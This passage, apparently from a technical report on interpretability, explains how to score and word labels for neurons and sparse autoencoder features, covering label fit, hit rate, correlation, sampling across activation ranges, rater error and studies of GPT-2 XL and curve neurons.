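For the imaginary "pet" unit, which is active on only the three pets among six animals, label fit and hit rate each give a perfect score to at least one wrong label, while scores that take both kinds of error into account do not:

| Label | Label fit | Hit rate | Intersection over union | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
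| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | undefined |

Correlation has no value for "animal" because all six images show one, so the label never varies.

### Testing the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues collected 18 scores, most of them from earlier studies, and checked whether each could detect a label that is too narrow or too broad. They started with a unit, its correct label and a record of which inputs carry that label, then altered the record in two ways:

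- In the **missing-labels test**, they removed the label from a random half of the inputs that carry it. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
- In the **extra-labels test**, they added the label to random inputs until about twice as many carried it. This imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

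A good score should fall both times. The researchers counted a fall only if it was larger than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score passed if it fell by that much for more than 90% of units. They ran the tests on eight sets of real units from image and language models, and on simulated units that match their label perfectly. In hidden layers, where nobody knows the correct label, they used the class or group of classes that matched the unit best as its label.

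Five scores passed:

- **Correlation** measures how closely the activation rises and falls with the label. For activations a and label values c, it is the average of (a − μₐ)(c − μ_c) ÷ (σₐσ_c), where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation.
- **Cosine similarity** is the same calculation without subtracting the means first.
- **F1** is 2 × label fit × hit rate ÷ (label fit + hit rate), which is low if either rate is low.
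- **Intersection over union (IoU)** is the score that Network Dissection uses, applied here to whole inputs rather than areas of an image. F1 equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU), so the two always rank labels in the same order.
- **AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, applies when a label has degrees, such as a model's confidence that it is present. It is the average hit rate as one lowers the bar for counting the label as present until it covers every active input.

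The table shows how often some of the scores fell for real units. Its last column comes from a separate experiment on units with known meanings, such as those in the final layer of a classifier. The researchers scored every unit-label pair and measured how reliably the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gets 1, and guessing gets about 0.

| Score | Fell with half the labels missing | Fell with twice as many labels | Ranking of correct labels |
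|---|---|---|---|
| Label fit | 98.66% | 0.00% | 0.6722 |
| Hit rate | 45.73% | 99.81% | 0.8039 |
| Accuracy | 23.79% | 70.37% | 0.7215 |
| F1 | 93.68% | 99.82% | 0.8140 |
| IoU | 93.62% | 99.81% | 0.8140 |
| AUPRC | 95.61% | 99.46% | 0.8406 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.45% | 99.26% | 0.8666 |
| Correlation, random inputs | 99.41% | 99.92% | 0.8765 |
| Correlation, half top samples and half random inputs | 87.83% | 60.26% | 0.6606 |

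The 0.00% for label fit follows from its definition. Adding the label to more inputs can't reduce the share of active inputs that carry it, so no unit could have passed.

How much this matters depends on which wrong labels are available. For a vision transformer's 1,000 class units, with only the class names as candidates, label fit ranked the pairs almost perfectly (0.9989). Adding 400 broader categories, such as groups of related animals, and units for them lowered the figure to 0.0832, because a unit for one breed of dog scores just as well with the label "dog" or "animal" as with its breed name. Correlation fell only from 0.9998 to 0.9399. A human study that checks only top samples may therefore look reliable if it doesn't include broader labels.

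Real mistakes are less random than the ones in these tests, so the researchers repeated the extra-labels test with actual broader categories. Label fit still never fell, and correlation fell for 99.58% of units. They call the results "essentially identical", which is true of the main conclusion. But balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active and inactive inputs, fell for 64.53% of units with real categories and for none with random extra labels.

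Passing both tests doesn't guarantee that a score is good. The averages also hide some failures. In the last layer of a network for recognising places, F1 fell for only 57% of units in the missing-labels test. Adding 1 to every activation in a model of bird attributes cut cosine similarity's ranking score from 0.90 to 0.04, although the next layer could easily cancel such a constant. Correlation's score didn't change, because correlation subtracts the mean.

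### Why rare activation hides a bad label

Most of the failures occur because the unit and its label are rare. Suppose a unit is active on a share g of the inputs and its label fits perfectly. The extra-labels test then adds the label to another share g of the inputs, on which the unit is inactive.

Suppose a unit activates on a share g of inputs, and its label fits all of those inputs and equally many others. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which activation and label agree, is then 1 − g, compared with 1 for a label that matches the activation exactly. If g is 0.1%, accuracy is 0.999, even though half the inputs that carry the label don't activate the unit. A label that fits no input would also score 0.999. Intersection over union (IoU) ignores inputs that have neither the label nor the activation, so it falls from 1 to 0.5 however small g is. F1 falls to 0.67, and for rare units correlation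 falls to about 0.71.

Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in AUC, the probability that a random active input fits the label better than a random inactive one. They point out that the two-image task used by Zimmermann and colleagues measures something close to AUC. A person with too broad an idea of the unit can therefore still do well on the task.

Mixing top samples with random inputs damages even a good score. In the version that the researchers tested, a sample contained 25 of the most strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones. A broad label fits all the top inputs, so only the random ones can expose it. The probability that they include at least one of the wrongly labelled inputs is 1 − (1 − g)²⁵:

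| Share of inputs that activate the unit | Chance of sampling a wrongly labelled input | Simulated units whose correlation fell |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The simulations match the formula closely, so the failure comes from the sample rather than from correlation itself. This failure is most serious for sparse autoencoder features, which are active on very few inputs.

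### Tests on generated inputs

Generating inputs from a label removes the need to find rare examples, but it tends to favour narrow labels. To test "dog", a researcher might generate 50 pictures of dogs and compare the unit's activations on them with its activations on 50,000 ordinary photographs. If 5,000 of those photographs also show dogs, the comparison wrongly counts most of the dog images as images without dogs.

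A score that penalised missing labels would therefore reject "dog" even if it were correct. Researchers usually avoid this by choosing a score that missing labels barely affect, such as the average activation on the generated pictures minus the average on the photographs. But this score can't penalise "komondor" for leaving out the other dogs. In the missing-labels test, the score fell for only 59.81% of units. SIEVE's activation rate has the same limitation.

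Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated inputs only to measure the hit rate, and using real inputs that activate the unit to estimate how well the label fits. They then combine the two measures into an F1 score. Alternatively, a model could check every photograph for dogs, so the comparison would no longer depend on which pictures came from the prompt.

### GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL

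Tests of neuron labels in language models show that a high score can be misleading. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. The labels were tested by simulation, in which GPT-4 used a label to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. Each label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations on ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random.

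About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of them in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the label covers and on nothing else. They counted any activation above zero as active.

To find the hit rate, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that the label covers, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron was active on that sentence. To find label fit, they searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covers it. They also checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the mistakes and ambiguous cases.

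| Measure | Average for GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|
| Hit rate (the authors' "precision") | 0.64 |
| Label fit (their "recall") | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.56 |

Even for the best-scoring labels, the neuron was inactive on about a third of what the label covers, and the label missed half of what activates the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, labelled "color-related words", was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

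The labels contain information, since labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. The strict threshold makes the labels seem to fit worse than they would for strong activations alone, but it can't explain the missed words, because a higher threshold would only lower the hit rate.

Across the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score, so a researcher choosing among these neurons couldn't use the score to find the better labels. The score may still be useful in general, because all the audited neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range makes any correlation hard to detect.

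Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The label's hit rate is 50% if both years are equally common in the test. All five top texts contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. Only a random text with "2001" can reveal the mistake, and if one text in a thousand contains it, the chance of finding one among five random texts is about 0.5%. Bills and colleagues had noticed that their explanations were too broad, an error that such a sample is likely to miss.

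The audit also tested whether the neurons affect the output in the way their labels suggest. For example, the researchers might give GPT-2 XL the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replace a "years" neuron's activation with its value for a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to match. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons affect the output this way. A single neuron may be the wrong unit to test, because other neurons can carry the same information. However, a linear classifier that combined 16 neurons with similar labels reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for one that combined 16 random neurons from the same layer.

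### Newer tests for language models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, replaced the prediction of exact activations with simpler questions. In a test called detection, a language model reads a label and decides which of several texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activate the feature. Smaller, cheaper models can answer these questions, so researchers can test labels on more texts. The activating texts also come from all ten deciles of the feature's activations rather than only the highest.

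This makes it easier to detect labels that fit only the strongest activations, but labels that are too broad can still pass. EleutherAI's detection test uses 20 random texts on which the feature is inactive. Suppose a feature is active on 0.03% of texts, and its label fits all of these and 1% of the rest. Only about 3% of the texts that fit the label activate the feature, yet there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 inactive texts fits the label, in which case the test would miss the problem.

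One way to test a label is to search for counterexamples. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a forum post about agents that label features, requires a label to account for most of a feature's activations and to survive "break testing" on edge cases and weaker activations. Such a search can find errors that random texts miss, but it can't show how often the label is wrong, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find each error.

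*NeuronScope* (2026), a system for explaining polysemantic neurons in language models, still scores labels by simulation, using texts that were not used to write the labels. Holding these texts back prevents a label from scoring well merely because it describes the examples that produced it. The choice of held-out texts determines whether the score can also detect an overly broad label.

### The cost of random inputs

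Random samples have to be large when the unit rarely activates or the concept rarely appears, and someone has to check whether the label fits each input. At the rates paid in the crowdsourced study by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, having three people check one label against 50,000 images would cost about $600.

The final version of that study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), reduces the cost with the weighted sampling described earlier, known as importance sampling. Let ā and c̄ be the activation and the label value after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The correlation is then the average of ā × c̄ over all images. With n images drawn from a distribution q, the estimate is

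ρ̂ = (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)] āᵢ c̄ᵢ

Here p is the probability of drawing an image under uniform sampling, which is 1/N for N images. Each image's weight is p ÷ q. The weighted mean and standard deviation of the label come from the same sample.

The best q samples each image with probability proportional to the size of ā × c̄, because images where this is larger contribute more to the average. The study is trying to find c̄, so it uses a rough guess from SigLIP in its place. The sampling rule gives 80% weight to probabilities based on this guess and 20% to uniform sampling. The uniform part gives every image some chance of selection and, however wrong SigLIP is, prevents any image from counting more than five times as much as it would under uniform sampling.

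An invented example shows what the correction does. A unit is active on 100 of 10,000 images, and a researcher wants to test the label "dog". She samples 50 of the active images and 50 of the 9,900 others. Raters find dogs in 40 of the 50 active images and one of the 50 inactive ones.

| | Active images | Inactive images |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the dataset | 100 | 9,900 |
| Images in the sample | 50 | 50 |
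| Weight of each sampled image | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Dogs found in the sample | 40 | 1 |
| Estimated dogs in the dataset | 80 | 198 |

Applying the weights lowers the correlation between activation and label from 0.79 to 0.47. The single dog among the inactive images represents about 198 others, so the unit probably misses most dogs, with an estimated hit rate of 29%.

The corrected estimate is still very uncertain. It would have been 0.89 if the 50 inactive images had included no dogs, and 0.36 if they had included two. Weighting corrects the bias towards active images but can't make up for having so few inactive images of dogs in the sample. SigLIP helps by making inactive images that probably show dogs more likely to be sampled than other inactive images.

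How much SigLIP helps depends on how well it recognises the concept. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* reports the average error for 2,048 units in ResNet-50, with 180 images per unit and no mistakes by raters. The error is the gap between the estimated and true correlation, as a share of the true correlation.

| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Units | Error, uniform sampling | Error, guided by SigLIP |
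|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 (near chance) | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

A poor guide does no harm on average but helps little. For concepts that no low-compute model recognises, sampling images in proportion to the square of ā still works much better than uniform sampling.

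### Mistakes by raters

The people who check the images also make mistakes, and these matter more when the concept is rare. The crowd workers in *Beyond Top Activations* answered wrongly about 23% of the time. If 50 of 50,000 images show the concept, one worker with that error rate would find it in about 38 of those 50 and wrongly report it in nearly 11,500 others.

The study therefore uses Bayes' rule to turn several workers' answers into a probability. If an image has a 5% prior chance of showing the concept and two of three workers say it does, the probability rises to only 15%, compared with 66% if all three say so. A majority vote would treat both cases as certain. The prior can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP.

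Guided sampling reduced the number of images needed about 13-fold, and combining answers this way reduced the ratings needed per image about 3-fold. Together, the two methods cut the cost of a study of 1,000 pairs of units and labels from about $90,000 to $2,160. In the 2025 version, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated larger savings, including the factor of 30 for sampling, but they also gave the workers' error rate as only 13%.

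Even with these savings, each result is imprecise. With 180 images and three workers per image, the expected error for one label is about 20% with SigLIP's prior and 25% with a uniform prior. SigLIP alone is about as accurate as 800 human ratings without its prior. With only a few dozen ratings per label, a researcher would do better to use SigLIP, and human ratings alone become the best choice only above about 1,000.

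### How current labels score

The resulting study tested labels from five methods on 100 units in each of two networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Each linear explanation was limited to one concept to make the comparison fair. INVERT takes its labels from the names of classes and groups of classes. DnD and MAIA use language models, and MAIA can also generate and edit images to test possible labels. The table gives the average correlation.

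| Method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, uniform prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

All the scores are low. A correlation of 0.245 accounts for about 6% of the variation in activation. This is partly because a single yes-or-no label can't predict how strong an activation will be, and raters' mistakes can lower the scores further. But these limits apply to every method, and the more elaborate ones did no better than the simple ones. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this partly to their focus on highly activating images, which makes their labels too specific.

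Linear explanations came first in every column, probably because the method fits the whole activation range. However, SigLIP also helped to produce its labels, so using SigLIP as the prior could favour them. With a uniform prior, the method's lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant in either network, although it still did significantly better than the other three methods.

A separate test judged the labels without SigLIP. For each class in a new dataset, the researchers picked the ResNet-50 unit whose label was closest to the class name and measured how well its activation identified that class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, units chosen using linear explanations had an average AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.763 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.751 for INVERT and 0.697 for DnD. On a dataset of places, linear explanations and CLIP-Dissect were nearly tied at 0.727 and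 0.726.

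## How should such an explanation be sampled, worded and qualified?

Labels based only on highly activating samples are often too specific. The simplest remedy is to show different samples to the people and models that write the labels. Wording also matters, because even a good label misleads when the sentence around it claims more than anyone has tested.

### Sampling the whole activation range

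Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, measured how much wider sampling helps. Their EleutherAI study, which introduced the detection and fuzzing tests, used more than 500 features from a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B language model. Another language model labeled each feature from 40 short passages that activate it.

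The researchers tested each label on 100 passages that activate the feature (ten from each tenth of its activations) and 100 that don't. Besides detection and fuzzing, they used an embedding test, in which a small model scores how similar each passage is to the label. Guessing would score about 0.5 on all three. The table gives the median scores.

| Passages used to write the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
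|---|---|---|---|
| The highest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| A random draw from all activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| A draw from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Wider sampling raises scores by two to four points on the first two tests and lowers them by two to four on the third. These changes are small compared with the differences between features. With top passages, the middle half of the features had fuzzing scores from 0.64 to 0.83. Showing 40 passages instead of 10 helped about as much as sampling more widely.

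Labels based on top passages were better at ruling out text that doesn't activate the feature but missed more of the weaker activations, a trade-off the medians don't show. For one feature, the top passages led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The wider sample led to a label that also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The feature seems to respond to a string of letters, which wasn't clear from the top passages alone.

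For another feature, wider sampling made the label much worse. The top passages produced a label about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 on detection. The wider sample produced a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. The test covered the whole range of activations, so the food label must have fitted many of the weaker ones too. The labelling model failed to find the pattern in the more mixed sample.

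Sampling is difficult partly because strong activations are rare. If a unit's positive activations follow an exponential distribution, 90% of a sample of 10,000 lie in roughly the bottom quarter of the range. Taking four passages from each decile then gives 36 weak activations and only four stronger ones.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use a compromise for features from transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. They sort a feature's activations into 20 bins and give each activation a weight of 1/n^0.9, where n is the number of activations in its bin. A bin with 10,000 activations has a total weight of about 2.5, and a bin with ten has about 1.3, so the first draw is only twice as likely to come from the larger bin, instead of 1,000 times.

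They still warn that highlighting the active words in such samples often leads to labels like "variety of words on variety of topics". Their remedy is to trace which earlier words contributed to each activation, hide the rest, and group the samples by what caused the activation. This requires access to the model's weights and much more computation. A simpler precaution is to show the top samples separately from those drawn from across the activation range, with their activations, so that the weak samples don't obscure the pattern in the strong ones.

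### Drawing from a wider top group

A researcher can also sample from near the top of the range instead of taking only the very highest activations. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) describes the usual procedure for language models, in which the labelling model sees the five sentences with the highest activations. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduced a variant called MaxAct* in *FADE*. *Circuit Insights* uses it as a baseline, drawing 15 inputs at random from the 1,000 with the highest activations.

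Drawing samples at random from a larger set of strongly activating ones, instead of using only the very top few, makes the label depend less on extreme or nearly identical inputs. If a second meaning accounts for a tenth of the top 1,000 samples but none of the top 15, a random draw of 15 from the 1,000 has a 79% chance of including at least one example of it. But the draw will include only one or two on average, and the labelling model may treat them as noise.

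The top 1,000 samples reach further down the activation range for some units than for others. They account for only about a tenth of the average ResNet-50 channel's effect on the output, but they include every activation of a sparse feature that is active on fewer than 1,000 inputs.

There is little direct evidence that the wider draw improves labels. Puri and colleagues found that, for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, labels from MaxAct* matched activations on real text better than labels from an earlier method. But they attributed this to how the earlier method's labelling model had been trained. They had also changed the prompts and how the text was prepared, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of samples.

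### Giving a unit several labels

A polysemantic unit may need more than one label. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) take 1,000 texts spread over the top 1% of a unit's activations, sort them into five clusters by meaning, and have a language model label each cluster. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning, PRISM's labels include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

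To test a label, the researchers generated texts from it and calculated the AUC, the probability that such a text activates the neuron more than an ordinary text does. As a check, they repeated the test with other neurons' labels.

| Labels for GPT-2 XL neurons | AUC, best of five labels | AUC, average of five labels |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM's labels | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Labels from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

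The best of PRISM's five labels for a neuron scores 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an older method that gives each neuron one label. This comparison overstates PRISM's advantage, because the best label is known only after the test, and even labels from other neurons reach 0.65 when picked that way. PRISM's average label is no better than the older method's single label. The five usually include a good one, but readers can't tell which it is unless someone tests them all.

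The gain also seems to depend on the kind of unit. For sparse autoencoder features in a Gemma model, the best of PRISM's five labels scored 0.54, while another method's single label scored 0.58. PRISM also takes all its texts from the top 1% of activations, so it can miss a meaning that appears only at weaker activations.

A list of labels is also a broader claim than a single label. Suppose a unit is active on 60 of a dataset's 80 dog images, 30 of its 300 mop images and 10 other images. The label "dog" has a label fit of 60% and a hit rate of 75%. Changing it to "dog or mop" raises the label fit to 90% but lowers the hit rate to 24%. A researcher who gives several labels should therefore report both rates for each label and for the whole list.

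### Adding counterexamples

A unit's top samples can't include a dog that fails to activate it. Kim and colleagues addressed a similar gap in explaining a model through typical samples, or prototypes, in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (2016). They added "criticisms", which the review *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes as showing what the prototypes fail to capture.

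For a single unit, the typical samples would come from the middle of its active range, because top samples are extremes. If the unit were labeled a dog detector, the criticisms would be images without dogs that activate it strongly and images of dogs that don't activate it. Showing three Monarch images that don't activate AlexNet's butterfly unit beside its top samples would have given readers a reason not to call it a Monarch detector.

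Strongly activating exceptions are easy to find by reading further down the ranking. Misses are harder to find because someone has to know which images show dogs. A few chosen counterexamples don't show how common such cases are, so the display should still include the label fit and the hit rate.

Good counterexamples are close to what the label describes. Paulo and colleagues suggest looking for them among inputs that activate similar features, because labels often don't distinguish between such features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that automates part of this work by proposing competing explanations and testing them with control prompts. This produced better labels than writing them in a single attempt.

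### A careful early study of curve neurons

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, took most of these precautions in a study of neurons that respond to curved lines. The network was GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, and much of the work concerned a single neuron, 3b:379. The researchers split the statement that these neurons detect curves into separate claims:

- **Causality:** the neurons respond to the curve itself, not to something that tends to occur with curves.
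- **Generality:** they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- **Purity:** they have no second, unrelated meaning.
- **Family:** together, they cover curves in every orientation.

Researchers studying a curve-detecting neuron began with random images from every level of its activation, including negative values from before the ReLU. Strong activations came from clear curves in the neuron's preferred orientation, and weak ones from flatter or slightly rotated curves. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative ones from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

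Many of the top images showed clocks, so a label based on them could easily have been "clock". To rule this out, the researchers calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to the activation, and found that the contributions came from the curves.

Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation and unrelated images. The images came in equal numbers from equally wide intervals of activation, and the four categories separated clearly by activation. Many of the images that activated the neuron but seemed unrelated turned out to contain faint curves. A check like this should also cover the apparent successes, because rechecking the failures alone can only make the label look better.

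Sampling equal numbers of images from each activation interval makes strong activations seem far more common than they are. When the researchers weighted the intervals by their real frequency, strong activations were almost invisible on the chart, and most of the images classed as curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all. The researchers attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves, and they don't report a hit rate for natural images.

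Instead, they estimated how much each category contributes to the neuron's average activation. If p(a) is the share of images with activation a, the contribution of category c is

Σ a p(a) P(c | a) ÷ Σ a p(a)

Curves and imperfect curves contributed 55%. The researchers consider this consistent with a curve detector and suggest that the rest comes from labelling errors and noisy images. But this small majority wouldn't rule out a modest second role.

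The strongest evidence comes from drawings, in which the researchers could change one property at a time. Simple drawn curves raised the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average. The neuron still responded when the radius, fill or colour changed, and it responded more to angles as their corners became rounder. But barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could also shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the claim of generality holds for broad trends, with some abrupt exceptions.

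Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, made a similar count for a CLIP neuron that responds to Donald Trump, labelling about 650 images by hand. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron also responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. "Donald Trump" is therefore a good label for the strongest activations, but a label for the whole range has to include these associates.

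### Three assumptions to avoid

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that pictures of what activates a neuron encourage three assumptions:

1. The pictures are representative of the neuron's behaviour.
2. The neuron is responsible for a clearly defined part of the task.
3. The neuron's behaviour is representative of the network's.

The ResNet-50 "snow and skiing" neuron shows how the first can fail, since many dog images activate it at lower levels. Against the second, Leavitt and Morcos cite a language-model neuron that became well known for tracking whether a text was positive or negative. When another team removed it, the network could still recognise sentiment almost as well.

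On the third, they describe training networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to particular classes. The networks performed about as well as they did without it, and sometimes better. So even a genuine dog neuron wouldn't show that the network relies on such neurons.

### Rewording "this unit means dog"

The sentence "This unit means dog" can lead readers to make all three assumptions. The table replaces it with wordings that make stronger claims as the evidence grows. Each wording applies only if the check in its row succeeded.

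| What the researcher has done | What the evidence allows |
|---|---|
| Looked at the top samples | "The images that activate this unit most show dogs." |
| Stated the dataset, k, its share of the data and the pooling rule | "Ranked by maximum activation, the top 20 of these 50,000 photographs (0.04%) all show dogs." |
| Measured label fit on a random sample of active images | "Most images that activate the unit show dogs." |
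| Measured the hit rate and false-alarm rate | "The unit is active on dogs more often than on other images, but it misses most dogs." |
| Repeated the count across the activation range | "The stronger the activation, the more likely the image is to show a dog." |
| Compared the unit with random directions | "Few random directions fit any label this well." |
| Changed the dog and the background separately | "The dog itself activates the unit." |
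| Ablated the unit | "The unit helps the network recognise dogs." |

A failed check can also refute an earlier claim. If the activation stays the same after someone edits the dog out of an image, "dog" is the wrong label, even if every active image in the dataset shows a dog.

The technical settings in the second row can change the result. For example, Achtibat and colleagues point out that summing over a channel instead of taking the maximum can let negative activations in one part of an image cancel positive ones elsewhere. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices of this kind account for most of the variation in label scores. That study counts a feature as active above 0.1 in one language model and above 100 in another, because the two models' activations differ so much in scale. Readers therefore need to know both the threshold and the share of inputs above it.

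The random baseline has a precedent in TCAV, a method that tests whether a concept affects a network's prediction of a class. As Yeh and colleagues explain, TCAV counts a concept as related to the class only if its score differs significantly from the scores of random concepts.

The label also has to be precise enough for other people to apply. Puri and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". A language model given only this label will write about belts, and those texts don't reliably activate the feature. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free descriptions with a structured language, and its labels were more concise and consistent, with about the same accuracy. For labels in plain English, a short rule such as "dogs, including puppies and partly hidden dogs, but not wolves or toys" helps different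 raters count the same things.

### A filled-in example

The following invented record extends the earlier example of a unit that is active on 1,000 of 50,000 images and misses most of the dogs.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | Sparse autoencoder feature 212 in an image classifier |
| Label | Dog, including puppies and partly hidden dogs, but not wolves or toys |
| Probe dataset | 50,000 photographs, 5,000 of them with dogs |
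| Pooling and threshold | Maximum over all positions; active means above zero (2% of images) |
| Top samples | 20 images (0.04% of the dataset), all with dogs |
| Label fit | 600 of 1,000 active images (60%) |
| Hit rate | 600 of 5,000 images with dogs (12%) |
| False-alarm rate | 400 of 45,000 images without dogs (0.9%) |
| Range covered | All active images; from the strongest fifth to the weakest, 98%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 22% show dogs |
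| Random baseline | Of 100 random directions, 34 had a top 20 that all fitted one label, but only 2 had a label fit of 60% or more over their top 1,000 |
| What activates it | Painting out the dog made the feature inactive in 83 of 100 images; painting out as much background did so in 9 |
| Effect on the output | Ablation caused 54 more errors on the 600 active images with dogs and 9 more on the 400 without |
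| Not tested | Drawings, other image collections |

A caption could condense this to: "Feature 212 is active mainly on photographs of dogs, especially at high activations, but it is inactive on 88% of dog photographs. Removing it causes some errors on the ones where it is active." The top 20 samples are not enough on their own, since a third of the random directions in the baseline had equally uniform top samples. The record also gives the number of dogs in the dataset because label fit depends on it.

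### Matching the evidence to the use

Few projects need every line of this record. The top samples are enough if the aim is to find something worth investigating, because a wrong guess wastes only the time spent testing it. Leavitt and Morcos also see intuition as a good starting point, provided it is followed by a test that could prove it wrong.

Debugging usually concerns one particular mistake. Suppose the network classifies a fox as a dog, and the invented feature is active on the picture. If the activation is in the weakest fifth, only 22% of images with similar activations show dogs, so saying that "the dog feature was active" explains little. The researcher needs to know what the feature responds to at that level and whether ablating it corrects this prediction.

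Using a label to edit a model requires evidence about how the feature affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between how well a label predicts where a feature is active and how well people can put into words the effect of changing that feature. For example, one feature makes Gemma produce words about reputation, although no simple description fits the text that activates it. A label based on top samples could accurately describe when a feature is active and still poorly predict what an edit will do.

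Puri and colleagues measure this effect by setting a feature to different strengths and counting how often the concept appears in the model's output:

faithfulness = (highest share − share with the feature at zero) ÷ (1 − share with the feature at zero)

If the concept appears in 10% of outputs with the feature at zero and in 55% at the most effective strength, the score is 0.5. If no strength raises the share, the score is zero. The score doesn't measure side effects, so an editor also has to check unrelated outputs. For example, removing the invented dog feature would also change the network's activations on 400 images without dogs.

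An audit often has to establish that something is absent, so misses are the main concern. To show with 95% confidence that a feature misses fewer than 1% of harmful requests, an auditor would have to test it on 299 random harmful requests without a miss, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. The result would apply only to requests like those in the sample, so requests reworded to avoid detection would need a separate test.
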